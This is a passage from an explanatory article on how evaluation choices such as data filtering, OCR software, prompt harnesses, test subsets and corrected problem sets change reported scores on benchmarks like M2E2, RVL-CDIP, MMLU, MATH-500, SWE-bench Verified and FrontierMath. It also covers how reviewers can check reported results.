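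To find out which part of the titles helped, Lassance and Clinchant made a version that marks whether a passage has a title without including the title. SPLADE scored 37.6 on it, no better than on the official passages, so the gain on the development queries came from the words of the titles. The presence of a title is in principle a leak, but SPLADE did not benefit from it in this experiment.

Scores also fall when a model is tested on a different version of the passages from the one it was trained on. SPLADE trained on the official passages fell from 37.7 to 36.9 when the researchers added titles only at test time, and SPLADE trained with titles fell from 38.5 to 36.8 when they removed the titles for testing. Someone who tests a published model on the other version will therefore get a lower score than its developers reported.

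The pattern was similar for rerankers, slower models that reorder the top results of a first search. Titles added 0.9 to 1.4 points on the development queries but brought no significant gain on either TREC set.

### Six ways to score M2E2

M2E2 shows how much such choices can add up when a benchmark has many processing steps. It tests whether systems can find events in 245 news articles, which contain 6,167 sentences and 1,014 images. Systems find events in the text and in the images, then link those that match. The benchmark has no training data, so researchers train on ACE 2005 for text and on SWiG, a collection of labeled photographs, for images. They then convert the labels to those of M2E2.

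In 2026, Seeberger and colleagues examined 15 published studies that used M2E2 and sorted their evaluation choices into six setups.

| Setup | Trains on development data too | Corrects triggers with the answers | Uses a longer list of verbs | Scores only items with events | Scores text arguments loosely | Links between text and image |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | no | no | no | unstated | no | unstated |
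| 2 | yes | yes | yes | unstated | no | unstated |
| 3 | yes | yes | yes | no | no | predicted |
| 4 | yes | yes | yes | no | yes | predicted |
| 5 | no | yes | no | yes | no | predicted |
| 6 | no | no | unstated | yes | no | supplied |

In four setups, researchers correct the system's triggers with a script that consults the test answers and deletes some of the wrong predictions, for example every event with the trigger "deadly". They introduced it because the annotators of ACE 2005 and M2E2 mark events somewhat differently. Such a script can't be used on new text, because nobody knows the answers.

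SWiG labels each photograph with a verb, so image scores can depend on the table researchers use to map verbs to M2E2's event types. The original table covers 67 verbs, and some studies use a refined one with 73. Under loose scoring, a text argument counts as correct even if the system attached it to the wrong event of the same type.

Seeberger and colleagues built a simple model for each subtask and scored it first under a strict setup with none of these choices, then with each choice applied alone. The table shows the strict F1 and the change in points from each choice, with a dash where a choice doesn't apply.

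| | Text, events | Text, arguments | Images, events | Images, arguments |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Strict setup (F1) | 38.4 | 21.9 | 37.4 | 15.1 |
| Triggers corrected with the answers | +13.9 | +6.8 | – | – |
| Longer list of verbs | – | – | +7.0 | +3.1 |
| Only items with events | +27.8 | +10.7 | +30.0 | +14.5 |
| Loose scoring of arguments | – | +6.4 | – | +0.3 |

Also training on the development data had a much smaller effect. The loose scoring for images counts several overlapping predictions as correct matches for one argument. It made little difference here, but it added 8 points in a test with another object detector.

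Scoring only the sentences with events has the largest effect on the text scores. It removes 82% of the test set, reducing it from 6,167 sentences to 1,086. As in the invented example with company names, any prediction in the removed sentences would have been false.

F1 rises from 38.4 in the strict setup to 66.2 on the sentences with events, mainly because the model makes fewer false predictions. The text contains 1,297 events. In the strict setup, recall is 75.3% and precision 25.8%, so the model makes about 3,800 predictions, of which about 980 are correct and 2,800 false. On the sentences with events, recall is 77.5% and precision 57.8%, so it finds about 1,000 events and makes about 730 false predictions. This removes roughly three quarters of the false predictions.

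Changing only the test set would not have affected recall. Recall changed because Seeberger and colleagues also restricted the training data to items with events. The effect is much larger for images, where recall rose from 29.1% to 64.8%. In the strict setup, the image model made only 88 false predictions on the 623 images without events. Removing those alone would raise its F1 from 37.4 to about 44, so most of the 30-point gain on images comes from the change in training data. A model trained only on photographs of events learns to predict an event for every photograph, which is an advantage if every test photograph shows one.

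They measured the two effects separately for events that appear in both text and image.

| Training data | Test data | Precision | Recall | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All items | All items | 6.2 | 22.4 | 9.7 |
| All items | Only items with events | 50.4 | 22.4 | 30.9 |
| Only items with events | All items | 4.3 | 53.6 | 8.0 |
| Only items with events | Only items with events | 53.1 | 53.6 | 53.4 |

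Filtering only the test data cannot change recall, which stays at 22.4%. Filtering the training data raises the score on the filtered test data but lowers it on the full test data. Researchers who develop a system on the filtered test data may therefore adopt a training method that makes it worse on ordinary news, where most sentences and pictures show none of the eight event types.

Seeberger and colleagues also reran published systems, first in their original setups and then in the strict one. On images, X-MTL (2025) scored 70.7 and CAMEL (2023) scored 54.8 in the original setups, but in the strict one X-MTL scored 40.2 and CAMEL 41.4. On text, the two systems fell from about 53 to 39.1 and 38.5, barely above the simple model's 38.4. For events in both text and image, X-MTL fell from 65.6 to 8.8.

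The strict scores don't measure only ability either. The models learn from ACE 2005 but are tested on M2E2's annotation, so some of the false predictions may be events that ACE annotators would have marked. The event count also depends on who prepared the data. M2E2 has 1,297 text events according to Seeberger and colleagues, but 1,105 in the version that TextEE distributes.

### RVL-CDIP: a benchmark without its text

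A benchmark can make differences in preprocessing unavoidable by leaving out an input that many models need. RVL-CDIP, the standard test for sorting scanned documents by type, has 400,000 page images in 16 categories such as letter, invoice and resume. Many of the best systems read the text on the page, but RVL-CDIP supplies only the images, so each team has to extract the text itself with optical character recognition (OCR) software.

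Larson and Leach surveyed 34 papers with results on the benchmark in their October 2026 audit, *Data Quality in RVL-CDIP*. In 23 of them, researchers used an external OCR program. Nineteen papers name the program, and they used six kinds in total. Eight used the free program Tesseract, three used EasyOCR, and the other eight used commercial or in-house software. None of the 23 measured the quality of the extracted text. If a paper doesn't name its program, nobody can reproduce the score even with the model's code, because part of the model's input is unknown.

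Larson and Leach ran two of the programs, Tesseract and Amazon's commercial Textract, on all 400,000 pages. Textract produced 84.6 million words and Tesseract 69.3 million, 18% fewer. On a typical letter, memo, email or resume, the two programs agreed on 85% to 89% of the words, but on handwritten pages they agreed on only 9%. Despite its higher total, Textract found no text on 54% of the file folders, compared with 23% for Tesseract, though some of what Tesseract found there may be stray marks.

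They then trained identical models on the two sets of text and measured the share of test pages that each model classified correctly.

| Model | Tesseract | Textract | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear classifier on word counts | 81.96% | 90.23% | +8.27 |
| BERT | 86.66% | 92.54% | +5.88 |
| RoBERTa | 86.50% | 92.47% | +5.97 |
| LayoutLM | 89.39% | 93.50% | +4.11 |

A linear classifier on word counts scored higher with the OCR program Textract than LayoutLM, a neural network built for documents, scored with Tesseract, another OCR program. The published scores of successive versions of LayoutLM differ by only 0.19 to 0.82 points, so Larson and Leach conclude that an unrecorded choice of OCR program can change scores by more than the improvements researchers have been reporting.

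That comparison is a little unfair to the later versions. The four models in the table use only the extracted text and, in LayoutLM's case, the position of each word. LayoutLMv2 and LayoutLMv3 also use the page image, which may make up for badly read words. In the one earlier paper that varied the OCR program, UDoc, which also uses the image, scored 93.42%, 93.96% and 94.10% with three different programs, a range of only 0.68 points. But when Larson and Leach ran LayoutLMv2 with Tesseract in an earlier study, it scored 88.7%, 6.6 points below the figure its developers had published with Microsoft's software. That was not a controlled experiment, so the size of the effect on models that use the image remains uncertain. Even 0.68 points, however, is more than the difference in score between LayoutLMv2 and LayoutLMv3.

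The audit also found that about 10.5% of the labels are wrong, 35.2% of the test pages have a near-duplicate in the training set, and most pages carry a lawsuit identification code that helps models guess the category. Larson and Leach corrected each defect separately and retrained the models where necessary. For each of the four models in the table, the choice of OCR program changed accuracy more than any of these corrections did. Correcting the labels left the difference between the OCR programs almost unchanged. Removing the codes also left it almost unchanged for the linear classifier, so Textract did not help that model mainly by reading the codes better.

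Larson and Leach recommend that a benchmark supply the converted text along with the items, as it supplies labels and splits. The same problem arises when each team has to transcribe audio or extract features from tables. Supplying the conversion also removes the advantage of teams that can pay for better software. Larson and Leach have released the output of both programs for all 400,000 pages, with the program version and the position of every word, so new papers on RVL-CDIP can start from the same text. Older scores will stay hard to compare, because the difference in scores between the two programs depends on the model.

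## From 2023: subsets and revised versions of language-model benchmarks

Up to about 2020, researchers compared taggers, parsers and event extractors that had been trained on a benchmark's own training set. Large language models usually have not been, so evaluators no longer have to agree on a training set. But they still choose which items to ask, which version of them to use and how to word them. From 2023 on, evaluators made all three choices differently but published their scores under the same benchmark name. Newer models now outperform the models in most of these examples, but their scores can differ for the same reasons.

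### MMLU: development questions as worked examples

MMLU has four-option questions in 57 subjects. Each subject has five development questions, which evaluators put in the prompt (the text the model receives), with the correct answers, before the test question. These examples only show the model what kind of question is coming and how to answer, without changing its weights. An evaluator who leaves them out or formats them differently gives the model a slightly different test.

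The harness also has to turn the model's output into an answer. A language model assigns a probability to every possible continuation of its prompt, and a harness can use these probabilities in several ways:

- It can compare only the four letters A to D and take the most probable one.
- It can take the most probable continuation of any kind and mark it right only if it is the correct letter.
- It can compare the probabilities of the full text of the four options.

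Suppose the right answer is B, and the model gives "The" a probability of 30%, "B" 25% and each of the other letters less than 10%. The first method marks the model right, because B is the most probable letter. The second marks it wrong, because the model would have started its reply with "The". The third could mark it right or wrong. It tends to favor short options, because the probability of a text is the product of the probabilities of its words.

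*Every Eval Ever*, which argues for a shared record format, reports that LLaMA 65B scored 63.7 on MMLU with one evaluation harness and 48.8 with another. On about 14,000 test questions, that 14.9-point gap amounts to roughly 2,100 questions. Chance can't explain it, since the standard error of each score is only about 0.4 points. Guessing would score 25%, so LLaMA was 39 points above guessing with one harness and 24 with the other.

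Evaluators can at least document such choices. *Holistic Evaluation of Language Models* (2022), which describes a harness covering many benchmarks, does this for MATH, a set of competition problems. The harness puts eight worked examples in the prompt and prepares the data with the official code, except that it adds three hash signs after the instructions. It is unclear whether this change affects scores, but a reader who gets a different score can check it as a possible cause.

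### GPQA Diamond: prompts that made no significant difference

Newer models seem to be less sensitive to the prompt, at least on simple question-and-answer tests. GPQA Diamond has 198 difficult science questions with four options each. Epoch AI found that four public implementations of it each worded the prompt differently. Their default temperatures, which control how random the model's choice of words is, ranged from 0 to 1. Epoch AI then ran the open-weight model gpt-oss with different prompts and temperatures. The average scores ranged from 74% to 80%, but the differences were not statistically significant.

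That result is weaker evidence than it may seem, because six points on GPQA Diamond are only about 12 questions. At a score of 77%, a single run has a standard error of 3 points, so two independent runs would have to differ by about 8 points for the difference to be significant. The experiment makes a gap as large as LLaMA's on MMLU unlikely for this model, but a prompt effect of three or four points, enough to reverse the ranking of two similar models, could easily have gone undetected.

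Epoch AI also compared developers' own GPQA scores with its own runs. For each developer, it used the best model from 2023 to 2025 that it had tested itself. Most of the scores agreed closely. An exception was the October 2024 version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet. Anthropic reported 65%, but Epoch AI measured an average of 55% over 16 runs, with an uncertainty of 3 points. Epoch AI believes that evaluation settings caused the difference but could not identify which ones, because evaluators often don't report their prompt and temperature.

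Some older models scored below the 25% expected from guessing. Yi-34B-Chat averaged 15% and open-mistral-7b 13%. Epoch AI gives no points for an answer that doesn't follow the required format, so these scores partly measure whether a model can follow formatting instructions.

The company that hosts an open-weight model can affect the score too. When Epoch AI ran the same models through different hosts, some hosts cut answers short or refused requests because of traffic limits. Epoch AI counted requests that still failed after retries as wrong answers. One host did not receive the setting for how long gpt-oss should reason, so the model performed the same at all three reasoning settings. A reader who saw only the scores might have concluded that longer reasoning doesn't help.

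### MATH: 5,000 test problems or 500

Researchers redrew the split of the MATH benchmark for a good reason, and others then used the new version. In *Measuring Mathematical Problem Solving With the MATH Dataset*, Hendrycks, Burns and colleagues (2021) collected 12,500 problems from high school competitions and divided them into 7,500 for training and 5,000 for testing. Each solution ends in a boxed answer that a program can check. The best language model they tried solved 6.9% of the test problems. They estimated that a model would need about 10³⁵ parameters to reach 40% if the trend in accuracy with model size continued.

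Two years later OpenAI researchers reported 78.2%, but on 500 problems. In *Let's Verify Step by Step*, Lightman, Kosaraju and colleagues (2023) trained a reward model, a program that grades solutions, to judge every step instead of only the final answer. People labelled about 800,000 steps in 75,000 solutions. As the project grew, the labellers had to label several solutions to the same training problem, and the researchers worried that the reward model would overfit to the 7,500 training problems. They therefore moved 4,500 of the test problems into the training set, bringing it to 12,000, and tested only on the remaining 500.

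They picked these 500 problems uniformly at random, checked that the mix of subjects and difficulty levels matched the full test set, and published the list. Other researchers have since adopted them as a benchmark, usually called MATH-500.

Combining the two splits can inflate a model's score. A model trained on Lightman and colleagues' 12,000 problems and tested on the original 5,000 has already seen 4,500 of the test problems, or 90%. If it solves a share u of the problems it hasn't seen and a share m of those it has, its score on the 5,000 is 0.1u + 0.9m. With u at 60% and m at 95%, the score would be 91.5%, and most of that would come from problems in its training data. The labelled solutions are public, so a developer could unknowingly cause this by adding them to a model's training data.

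Even without such an overlap, a score on the 500 problems only estimates the score on all 5,000. For a model that solves 78.2% of the full set, a random sample of 500 has a standard error of about 1.8 points, so about 95% of samples would give a score between 74.8% and 81.6%. Two models tested on the same 500 problems largely share this error, so it matters more when comparing one model's MATH-500 score with another model's score on the full test set.

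For the 78.2% score, the researchers also generated up to 1,860 solutions to each problem and let the reward model pick one. A MATH-500 score from a model that answers each problem once measures something different, even if the problems and marking are the same.

Lightman and colleagues also noted that many MATH problems appear on the internet, so a model may see test problems during training however the dataset is split. They removed the problems they could find from their extra mathematical training text but could not guarantee that none remained. They expected any that remained to help all the methods they compared about equally. This reasonably supports comparisons within the paper, since the large reward models started from the same base model, but not comparisons with another developer's model. They also tested on more than 200 questions from exams published after they had compiled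 the training data. The step-by-step reward model reached 72.9%, compared with 63.8% for one trained only on final answers.

The human scores on MATH come from a much smaller subset. Hendrycks and colleagues gave six university students 20 randomly chosen test problems, so each problem was worth five percentage points. A student who did not like mathematics solved 8, and a three-time gold medalist at the International Mathematical Olympiad solved 18, which gives the often-quoted range of 40% to 90%.

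Epoch AI tests models on another subset of MATH, the problems at level 5, which is the hardest level. It publishes the full record of each run for most of its benchmarks, but not for this one because of unresolved copyright discussions.

### SWE-bench Verified: 23 missing tasks

SWE-bench Verified tests whether a model can fix problems in real software. OpenAI released it in August 2024, after software engineers reviewed 1,699 tasks from an earlier benchmark and kept 500. Each task gives the model a program's code and a problem report from GitHub, a site where programmers share code. The model changes the code, and the task counts as solved if the changed code passes hidden tests.

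Running a task requires an old version of the software with all the packages it depends on, and some tasks fail for reasons unrelated to the model. OpenAI stated in its announcement of o3 and o4-mini that it had used a fixed subset of 477 tasks that it had validated on its own infrastructure. Epoch AI reports in *SWE-bench Verified* that it runs 484 tasks because 16 do not run reliably on its machines.

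A reader can work out how much a subset could change the score. If a model solves a share p of the 477 tasks, it has solved 477p tasks. It could solve none of the missing 23 or all of them, so its score on all 500 tasks lies between

477p/500 and (477p + 23)/500.

The two limits differ by 23/500, or 4.6 points, for any p. For a reported score of 74.9%, the full score lies between 71.5% and 76.1%. When the reported score is above 50%, the range extends further below it than above it, because failing all the missing tasks would change the score more than solving them all. At a reported 95%, the full score could be 4.4 points lower but only 0.2 points higher.

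| Tasks run | Where | Tasks left out | Uncertainty in the full score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 477 | OpenAI's runs of o3, o4-mini and GPT-5 | 23 | 4.6 points |
| 484 | Epoch AI's runs | 16 | 3.2 points |
| 489 | Anthropic's run of Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 11 | 2.2 points |
| 500 | Anthropic's runs of later models | 0 | none |

If a model scores 74.9% on 477 of a benchmark's 500 tasks, its score on all 500 could be anywhere from 71.5% to 76.1%, depending on the 23 tasks it did not attempt. Another model tested on all 500 is certainly better only if it scores above that range, and certainly worse only if it scores below it.

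The effect is probably much smaller. Epoch AI calculated that leaving out its 16 tasks would change GPT-5 Mini's score from 59.9% to 59.8%, and at least one model in an earlier set of runs had solved 11 of the 16. The usual reasons for leaving out a task, such as tests that need network access, also have little to do with its difficulty. But OpenAI left out 23 tasks, so Epoch AI's calculation doesn't establish the effect on OpenAI's scores.

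The 477 tasks need worst-case bounds because they were not chosen at random. Princeton's *SWE-bench Verified Mini*, which is cheaper to run, is a random selection of 50 tasks, so sampling theory applies. Worst-case bounds would be useless here, with 450 tasks missing. For a model that solves 75% of the full set, the score on 50 tasks has a standard error of 5.8 points, so it could easily be ten points too high or too low.

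The scaffold, the software that gives a model its tools and runs it step by step, usually affects scores more than the missing tasks do. According to Epoch AI, changing only the scaffold altered GPT-5's result on SWE-bench Verified by up to 11%, and that of Kimi K2 Thinking, an open-weight model, by up to 15%. Scores rose significantly when Epoch AI upgraded its scaffold and token limits in February 2026, and its default graph now shows only results from after the upgrade.

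In *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026), OpenAI announced that it would stop reporting scores on the benchmark. Engineers had reviewed 138 tasks that o3 failed to solve consistently in 64 attempts, and found serious faults in the tests or descriptions of 59.4% of them. One task's tests required a function named "get_annotation", a name the description did not mention, so many correct solutions failed. OpenAI also found that every leading model it tested could reproduce details of some tasks or their original fixes, which suggests that the models had seen them in training. Gemini 3 Flash reproduced parts of one fix when given only the task's identifier.

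Scores have continued to rise. Vals AI's *SWE-bench Verified*, an archived leaderboard from a company that tests models, lists Claude Opus 5 first as of September 2026, with 97%, or 485 of 500 tasks solved and 15 failed. OpenAI's 59.4% corresponds to 82 faulty tasks, so if the tests have not changed since, the model must have passed at least 67 tasks that OpenAI considered extremely difficult or impossible to solve as written. It may have seen the fixes in training or worked out what the tests required, but the score alone is not enough to determine which.

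Epoch AI now labels the benchmark "Flawed", and Vals AI no longer runs it on new models. OpenAI recommended SWE-bench Pro as a replacement, but its later audit, *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations*, estimated that about 30% of SWE-bench Pro's tasks are broken too.

### FrontierMath: private problems and a second version

Keeping the test items secret protects against this kind of leak, but it also stops outsiders from checking them. Epoch AI's FrontierMath is a set of original, very difficult mathematics problems, nearly all of them private. When OpenAI presented o3 in December 2024, it reported a score of just over 25%. At the time, according to Fortune (2025), Epoch AI put the scores of models such as GPT-4 and Gemini below 2%. In April 2025 Epoch AI tested the released version of o3 and measured about 10%.

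Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v1, old)*, the archived page for the first version, offers three possible explanations for the difference between OpenAI's result and Epoch AI's. OpenAI may have used a more powerful scaffold or given the model more computing power for each problem, or the difference may come from the problems. OpenAI's result came from a November 2024 set of 180 problems, and Epoch AI's from a February 2025 set of 290 private problems.

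The ARC Prize Foundation, which had tested a prerelease version of o3 on its own benchmark, said that the public o3 was also a different model and that all its compute settings were smaller than the one it had tested. According to a news report carried by Business Ghana, which quotes the foundation, OpenAI's December results had included a lower score that matched Epoch AI's. When presenting the 25%, an OpenAI executive had also said that it came from "aggressive test-time compute settings".

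The change of problems is unlikely to explain the whole gap. A score of 25% on 180 problems means about 45 solved. Suppose all 180 were still in the enlarged set of 300 problems, 10 of which Epoch AI made public. If the same model solved the same 45 problems and no new ones, and all 10 public problems were among those 45, it would still score 35 out of the remaining 290, or 12%. To get close to Epoch AI's 10%, a model that had solved a quarter of the old problems would have to solve none of the new ones. Differences in the model and its computing power therefore probably account for much of the gap, though nobody outside the two organisations can test this on the problems themselves.

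Outsiders can see FrontierMath scores but not the underlying data, partly for contractual reasons. Epoch AI's *Clarifying the Creation and Use of the FrontierMath Benchmark* explains that OpenAI commissioned the first 300 problems and owns them. OpenAI has all of these problems and their solutions, except for the solutions to a holdout set of 50. Epoch AI may test any model and publish the scores, but it can't share the questions or answers without OpenAI's written permission.

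Epoch AI also changed how it ran the first version. In November 2025 it raised the limit on the text a model could process per problem tenfold, because models kept reaching it, and then reran only a selection of recent strong models. When Grok 4 took the 48 private problems in Tier 4, the hardest part of the benchmark, connection errors affected 8 of them, and Epoch AI generally marked such problems wrong. Grok 4 scored 2%, or one problem. Depending on how many of the 8 it would have solved without the errors, its score could have been anywhere from 2% to 19%.

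In May 2026 Epoch AI announced that an AI-assisted review had flagged fatal errors in about a third of the problems. It released version 2 on 12 June. Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v2)* lists the changes:

| | Version 1 | Corrected | Removed | Version 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tiers 1–3 | 300 | 123 | 5 | 295 |
| Tier 4 | 50 | 12 | 7 | 43 |
| Total | 350 | 135 | 12 | 338 |

Epoch AI changed or removed 147 (42%) of the 350 problems. If the expected answers to all 147 had been wrong, a perfect solver would have scored only 58% on version 1. The highest possible score was probably higher, since some errors may not have affected the expected answer. In one public problem, which Epoch AI had already corrected in January 2026, several models had found the right answer to the problem as printed, but the expected answer was for the problem its writer had intended.

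According to Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026), models ranked similarly on versions 1 and 2, but all scores were higher on version 2. Claude Fable 5 led with 87% on Tiers 1–3 and 88% on Tier 4. If a reader compares these figures with an older model's score on version 1, part of the difference will be due to the corrections rather than the newer model's ability.

Only 12 of FrontierMath's 338 problems are public, so outsiders could not audit most of the benchmark as they could public datasets such as RVL-CDIP. The errors therefore stayed in it for about a year and a half, until Epoch AI's own review found them. Keeping the other 326 problems private has limited their circulation, but readers have to trust Epoch AI that they are now correct.

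### Train-before-Test: a shared training set again

These comparisons also don't account for what each model learned before the test. A model whose developer included many trivia questions in its training data will do well on a trivia benchmark, while another model may never have been trained on the format. Zhang, Dominguez-Olmedo and Hardt (2026), in *Train-Before-Test Harmonizes Language Model Rankings*, propose giving every model the same preparation. They fine-tune each one (train it a little further) on the benchmark's own training set before testing it.

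They tried this with 61 models on 24 benchmarks and measured how well the benchmarks agreed on the ranking of the models, using Kendall's τ. This statistic looks at every pair of models and checks whether two benchmarks put them in the same order. If C pairs are in the same order and D in the opposite order, and there are no ties,

τ = (C − D) / (C + D).

Kendall's τ is 1 for identical rankings and 0 when half the pairs are in opposite orders. The share of pairs in the same order is (1 + τ)/2.

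Zhang's *One Simple Fix That Makes LLM Benchmark Rankings Actually Agree*, a summary of the work for general readers, reports that the average τ between benchmarks rises from 0.52 without fine-tuning to 0.76 with it. On average, two benchmarks ranked 24% of pairs of models in opposite orders without fine-tuning and 12% with it.

| Benchmarks compared | τ, tested directly | τ, after fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|
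| All 24, average | 0.52 | 0.76 |
| NQ-Open (factual questions) with the others | 0.23 | 0.74 |
| Language-understanding benchmarks with each other | 0.54 | 0.75 |
| Mathematics benchmarks with each other | 0.55 | 0.84 |

The mathematics figures are the most informative, because benchmarks of the same skill should agree if they measure ability. These benchmarks disagreed under direct testing, which suggests that the scores partly reflected how well each model's earlier training happened to fit a particular benchmark.

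More agreement doesn't prove that the new rankings are more accurate, because fine-tuning might make models more alike and hide real differences in what they are good at. Zhang addresses this by measuring perplexity, which shows how well a model predicts ordinary text, before any fine-tuning. For base models, which have had no further training to follow instructions, the perplexity ranking agreed with the later benchmark rankings at a τ of 0.78, and fine-tuning can't have created that agreement. The argument is weaker for instruction-tuned models, the kind most people use, where τ was only 0.51.

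Zhang and colleagues recommend testing models directly to find which works best as it is, and fine-tuning them first when the plan is to adapt a model to new data. A ranking made after fine-tuning would therefore be of little use to someone choosing a chatbot. Fine-tuning also takes a lot of computation, since 61 models and 24 benchmarks require at least 1,464 training runs, and it doesn't work for a benchmark without a training set.

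*Test-time RL alignment exposes task familiarity artifacts in LLM benchmarks* (2026) avoids that last limit by replacing fine-tuning on a training set with reinforcement learning, in which a model learns from rewards, so it needs no training data from the benchmark. When tested directly, models ranked quite differently on GSM8K and MathQA, two sets of mathematics word problems. Their rankings were much more consistent after reinforcement learning. Because the method could overfit to the test questions, the researchers also checked it on held-out test sets. Fine-tuning and reinforcement learning both change the model itself, so outsiders can't use either on a model if they have access only to its answers.

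## 2020 to 2026: what dataset statistics and released code let reviewers check

A score does not show which items a team tested on, how it prepared them or what it trained on, so reviewers depend on what the team reports and releases. In 2020 Taillé and colleagues proposed that papers on relation extraction should at least describe the preprocessing and give the number of sentences, entity mentions and relations in each part of the split. They also wanted papers to state the metric clearly, using the agreed names for the strict, boundaries and relaxed criteria. At the time, they knew of only three recent papers that gave detailed counts.

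### Diagnosing a difference from counts

They collected the published totals for the two main corpora and added their own.

| Corpus | Who counted | Sentences | Entity mentions | Relations |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ACE 2005 | Li and Ji (2014) | 10,573 | 38,367 | 7,105 |
| ACE 2005 | Sanh and colleagues (2019) | 10,573 | 34,426 | 7,105 |
| ACE 2005 | Giorgi and colleagues (2019) | – | 38,383 | 6,642 |
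| ACE 2005 | Taillé and colleagues | 14,521 | 38,370 | 7,117 |
| CoNLL04 | Roth and Yih (2004) | 1,437 | 5,336 | 2,040 |
| CoNLL04 | Giorgi and colleagues (2019) | – | 14,193 | 2,048 |
| CoNLL04 | Taillé and colleagues | 1,441 | 5,349 | 2,048 |

A reader can use such a table to look for a single cause of each pattern. The later copy of ACE 2005 has 37% more sentences than Li and Ji's, with 38% more in the training set, 37% more in the development set and 34% more in the test set. The development and test sets still have exactly as many entity mentions as Li and Ji's (6,421 and 5,476). The cause therefore affected the whole corpus about equally and hardly changed the annotation. Either a different sentence splitter or a filter that dropped sentences without entities could explain this.

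A token count would help separate the two explanations, because a new sentence splitter leaves the word count roughly unchanged, while a filter reduces it. Taillé and colleagues counted 210,926 tokens in their copy but give no figure for Li and Ji's. Adding token counts to the proposed minimum would make the reported statistics more useful for diagnosis.

Giorgi and colleagues have the opposite pattern, with all the entities but about 7% fewer relations. Losing 7% of the documents would also have removed about 2,700 entity mentions, so the documents are probably all there. Some later step must have removed relations, perhaps because a sentence break fell between the two entities. If the test set lost the same share of its relations, it would have about 1,074 instead of 1,151. A system that found 690 relations would then have a recall of 64% instead of 60%, provided that it had missed all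 the relations that were removed.

They report 14,193 entity mentions for CoNLL04, where others found about 5,300. Since the number of relations is identical, they probably used the same text but counted something other than mentions, perhaps the words inside entities.

### Where counts stop helping

Two teams can report identical counts for quite different test sets. Suppose each team draws 100 test documents at random from the same 1,000 and trains on the rest. Both report 900 training and 100 test documents, but their test sets share only 10 documents on average (100 × 100 / 1,000), and between 5 and 15 in about 95% of cases.

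Counts that nobody chose are better evidence that two test sets are the same. Two different sets of 80 news documents would almost never contain exactly 5,476 entity mentions each, so Li and Ji's test set and the later copy, which match on this count, very likely contain the same documents. Language-model benchmarks often lack such incidental counts because each item is one question, and a team that tests on 500 questions may have no other count to report. If two teams each drew 500 of the 5,000 MATH test problems at random, their sets would share about 50.

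Counts also don't reveal changes that leave the totals the same. Adding page titles to the MS MARCO passages did not change the number of passages, and correcting a wrong answer does not change the number of questions.

A team may also report a question count that does not match the data it tested on. In *Benchmark Scores Are Pipeline-Dependent*, Berriche, Shalby and colleagues (2026) audited eight cybersecurity benchmarks and compared their documentation with the released files. The developers of one benchmark, SecBench, reported 47,910 questions but released only 3,000, of which 661 are in English. Berriche and colleagues could score only those 661. A team that runs the same 661 questions but copies the size from the original paper describes a test 72 times larger than the one it ran.

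### Sanh and colleagues: what only the code showed

Victor Sanh and colleagues built a system that learns several language tasks together, including finding entities and relations. For ACE 2005 they reported exactly the same numbers of sentences and relations as Li and Ji, so a reviewer comparing the totals would have been reassured. But their code had filtered out every sentence without a relation.

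The reported totals cannot describe the filtered data. If every sentence contains at least one relation, 7,105 relations can come from at most 7,105 sentences, not 10,573. Sanh and colleagues must have copied the totals from the earlier paper or counted before filtering. The only figure that looked wrong was the number of entity mentions, which was 10% too low, and a reviewer could easily have attributed that to a different release of the corpus.

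Most sentences in ACE 2005 contain no relation, so the filter removed many chances to make a false prediction. The code also scored relations by a looser rule than the strict criterion. One clue to this in the results was that Sanh and colleagues reported a relation score for a version of the system trained only on relations. That version could not earn a score under the strict criterion because it had never learned to mark and classify entities.

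Sanh and colleagues reported a relation F1 of 60.5, which was 0.9 points above the best strict score from the year before. Taillé and colleagues list it separately as not comparable with any other result, which they could do only because Sanh and colleagues had published their code. Teams that release nothing escape this kind of criticism, so finding more faults in papers with open code does not necessarily mean those papers are worse.

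### When the code misleads too

Released code shows what a program does when run as published, but it doesn't prove that the authors ran it that way. Kozłowski (2026), in *Forensic Reproducibility Audit of a Radiology Vision-Language Model Benchmark*, describes such a failure in a pilot study that compared two prompts, A and B, for writing reports on chest X-rays. The source code contained both prompts, but because of the order in which the program loaded its settings, all 60 calls to Claude, 30 intended for each prompt, used a third prompt, C. The file names and result tables were still labeled A and B. Kozłowski found the mistake by tracing the prompt text through the program to the point where it sent the request.

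A released dataset can also simply differ in size from the one a paper reports. Podstawski (2026), in *Auditing a Model-Hub Benchmark*, examined HuggingBench, a benchmark built from models and datasets shared on the website Hugging Face. For one of its tasks, the developers reported 28,682 test items but released 27,345.

### Five stronger checks

Authors can release several things that reveal more than counts do. They can release most of these even under a licence such as LDC's, which forbids sharing the text or processed copies of it.

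| What authors release | What it reveals | What it misses | Can authors of a licensed corpus release it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Identifiers of the test items | Different test items, overlap with training data | Changed text or labels under the same identifier | Usually, because a document name contains no text. Patient identifiers may be off limits |
| Hashes of the processed files | Any difference between two copies | Where the difference is, whether it matters, and whether either copy is right | Yes for whole files, but not for single words |
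| Scripts with fixed software versions | How the team split, filtered and relabelled the data | A different release of the corpus, or steps done by hand | Yes, if the scripts contain no corpus text |
| A statement of the final training data | Train+dev and outside data | Mistakes in the statement | Yes |
| The system's answer to each test item | A different metric, missing answers, a different subset | How the team trained and chose the model | Yes for labels and word positions, but not for long quotations |

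Readers can compare scores more precisely when a report lists the identifiers of the examples it used, not just their number. OpenAI stated that it ran 477 of the 500 tasks in SWE-bench Verified, so readers can put limits on the score for all 500. With the names of the 477 tasks and another model's result on each task, they could compare the two models on the same tasks.

The identifiers must mean the same thing in every copy of the data, and in HuggingBench they do not. According to Podstawski, the developers released the same user choices in six sets of files and renumbered the items in each. Between any two of the four sets that come with item names, at least 25,077 of the 25,080 items have different numbers, so a list of item numbers from one set would point to the wrong items in another. Names are safer than positions in a file, just as document names are safer than sentence numbers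 in ACE 2005.

A single hash (checksum) of a whole test set shows only whether two copies are identical. A hash of each item is much more useful to a reviewer because it also shows which items differ.

*Every Eval Ever* used hashes of this kind to compare official results from the HELM evaluation harness with its own repeated runs of three models on fourteen benchmarks. On one benchmark, which asks whether two product listings describe the same product, the official and repeated runs had no test items in common, although both followed the same HELM recipe. The paper traced this to a change in the order of the data rows, which led the recipe to select different test items.

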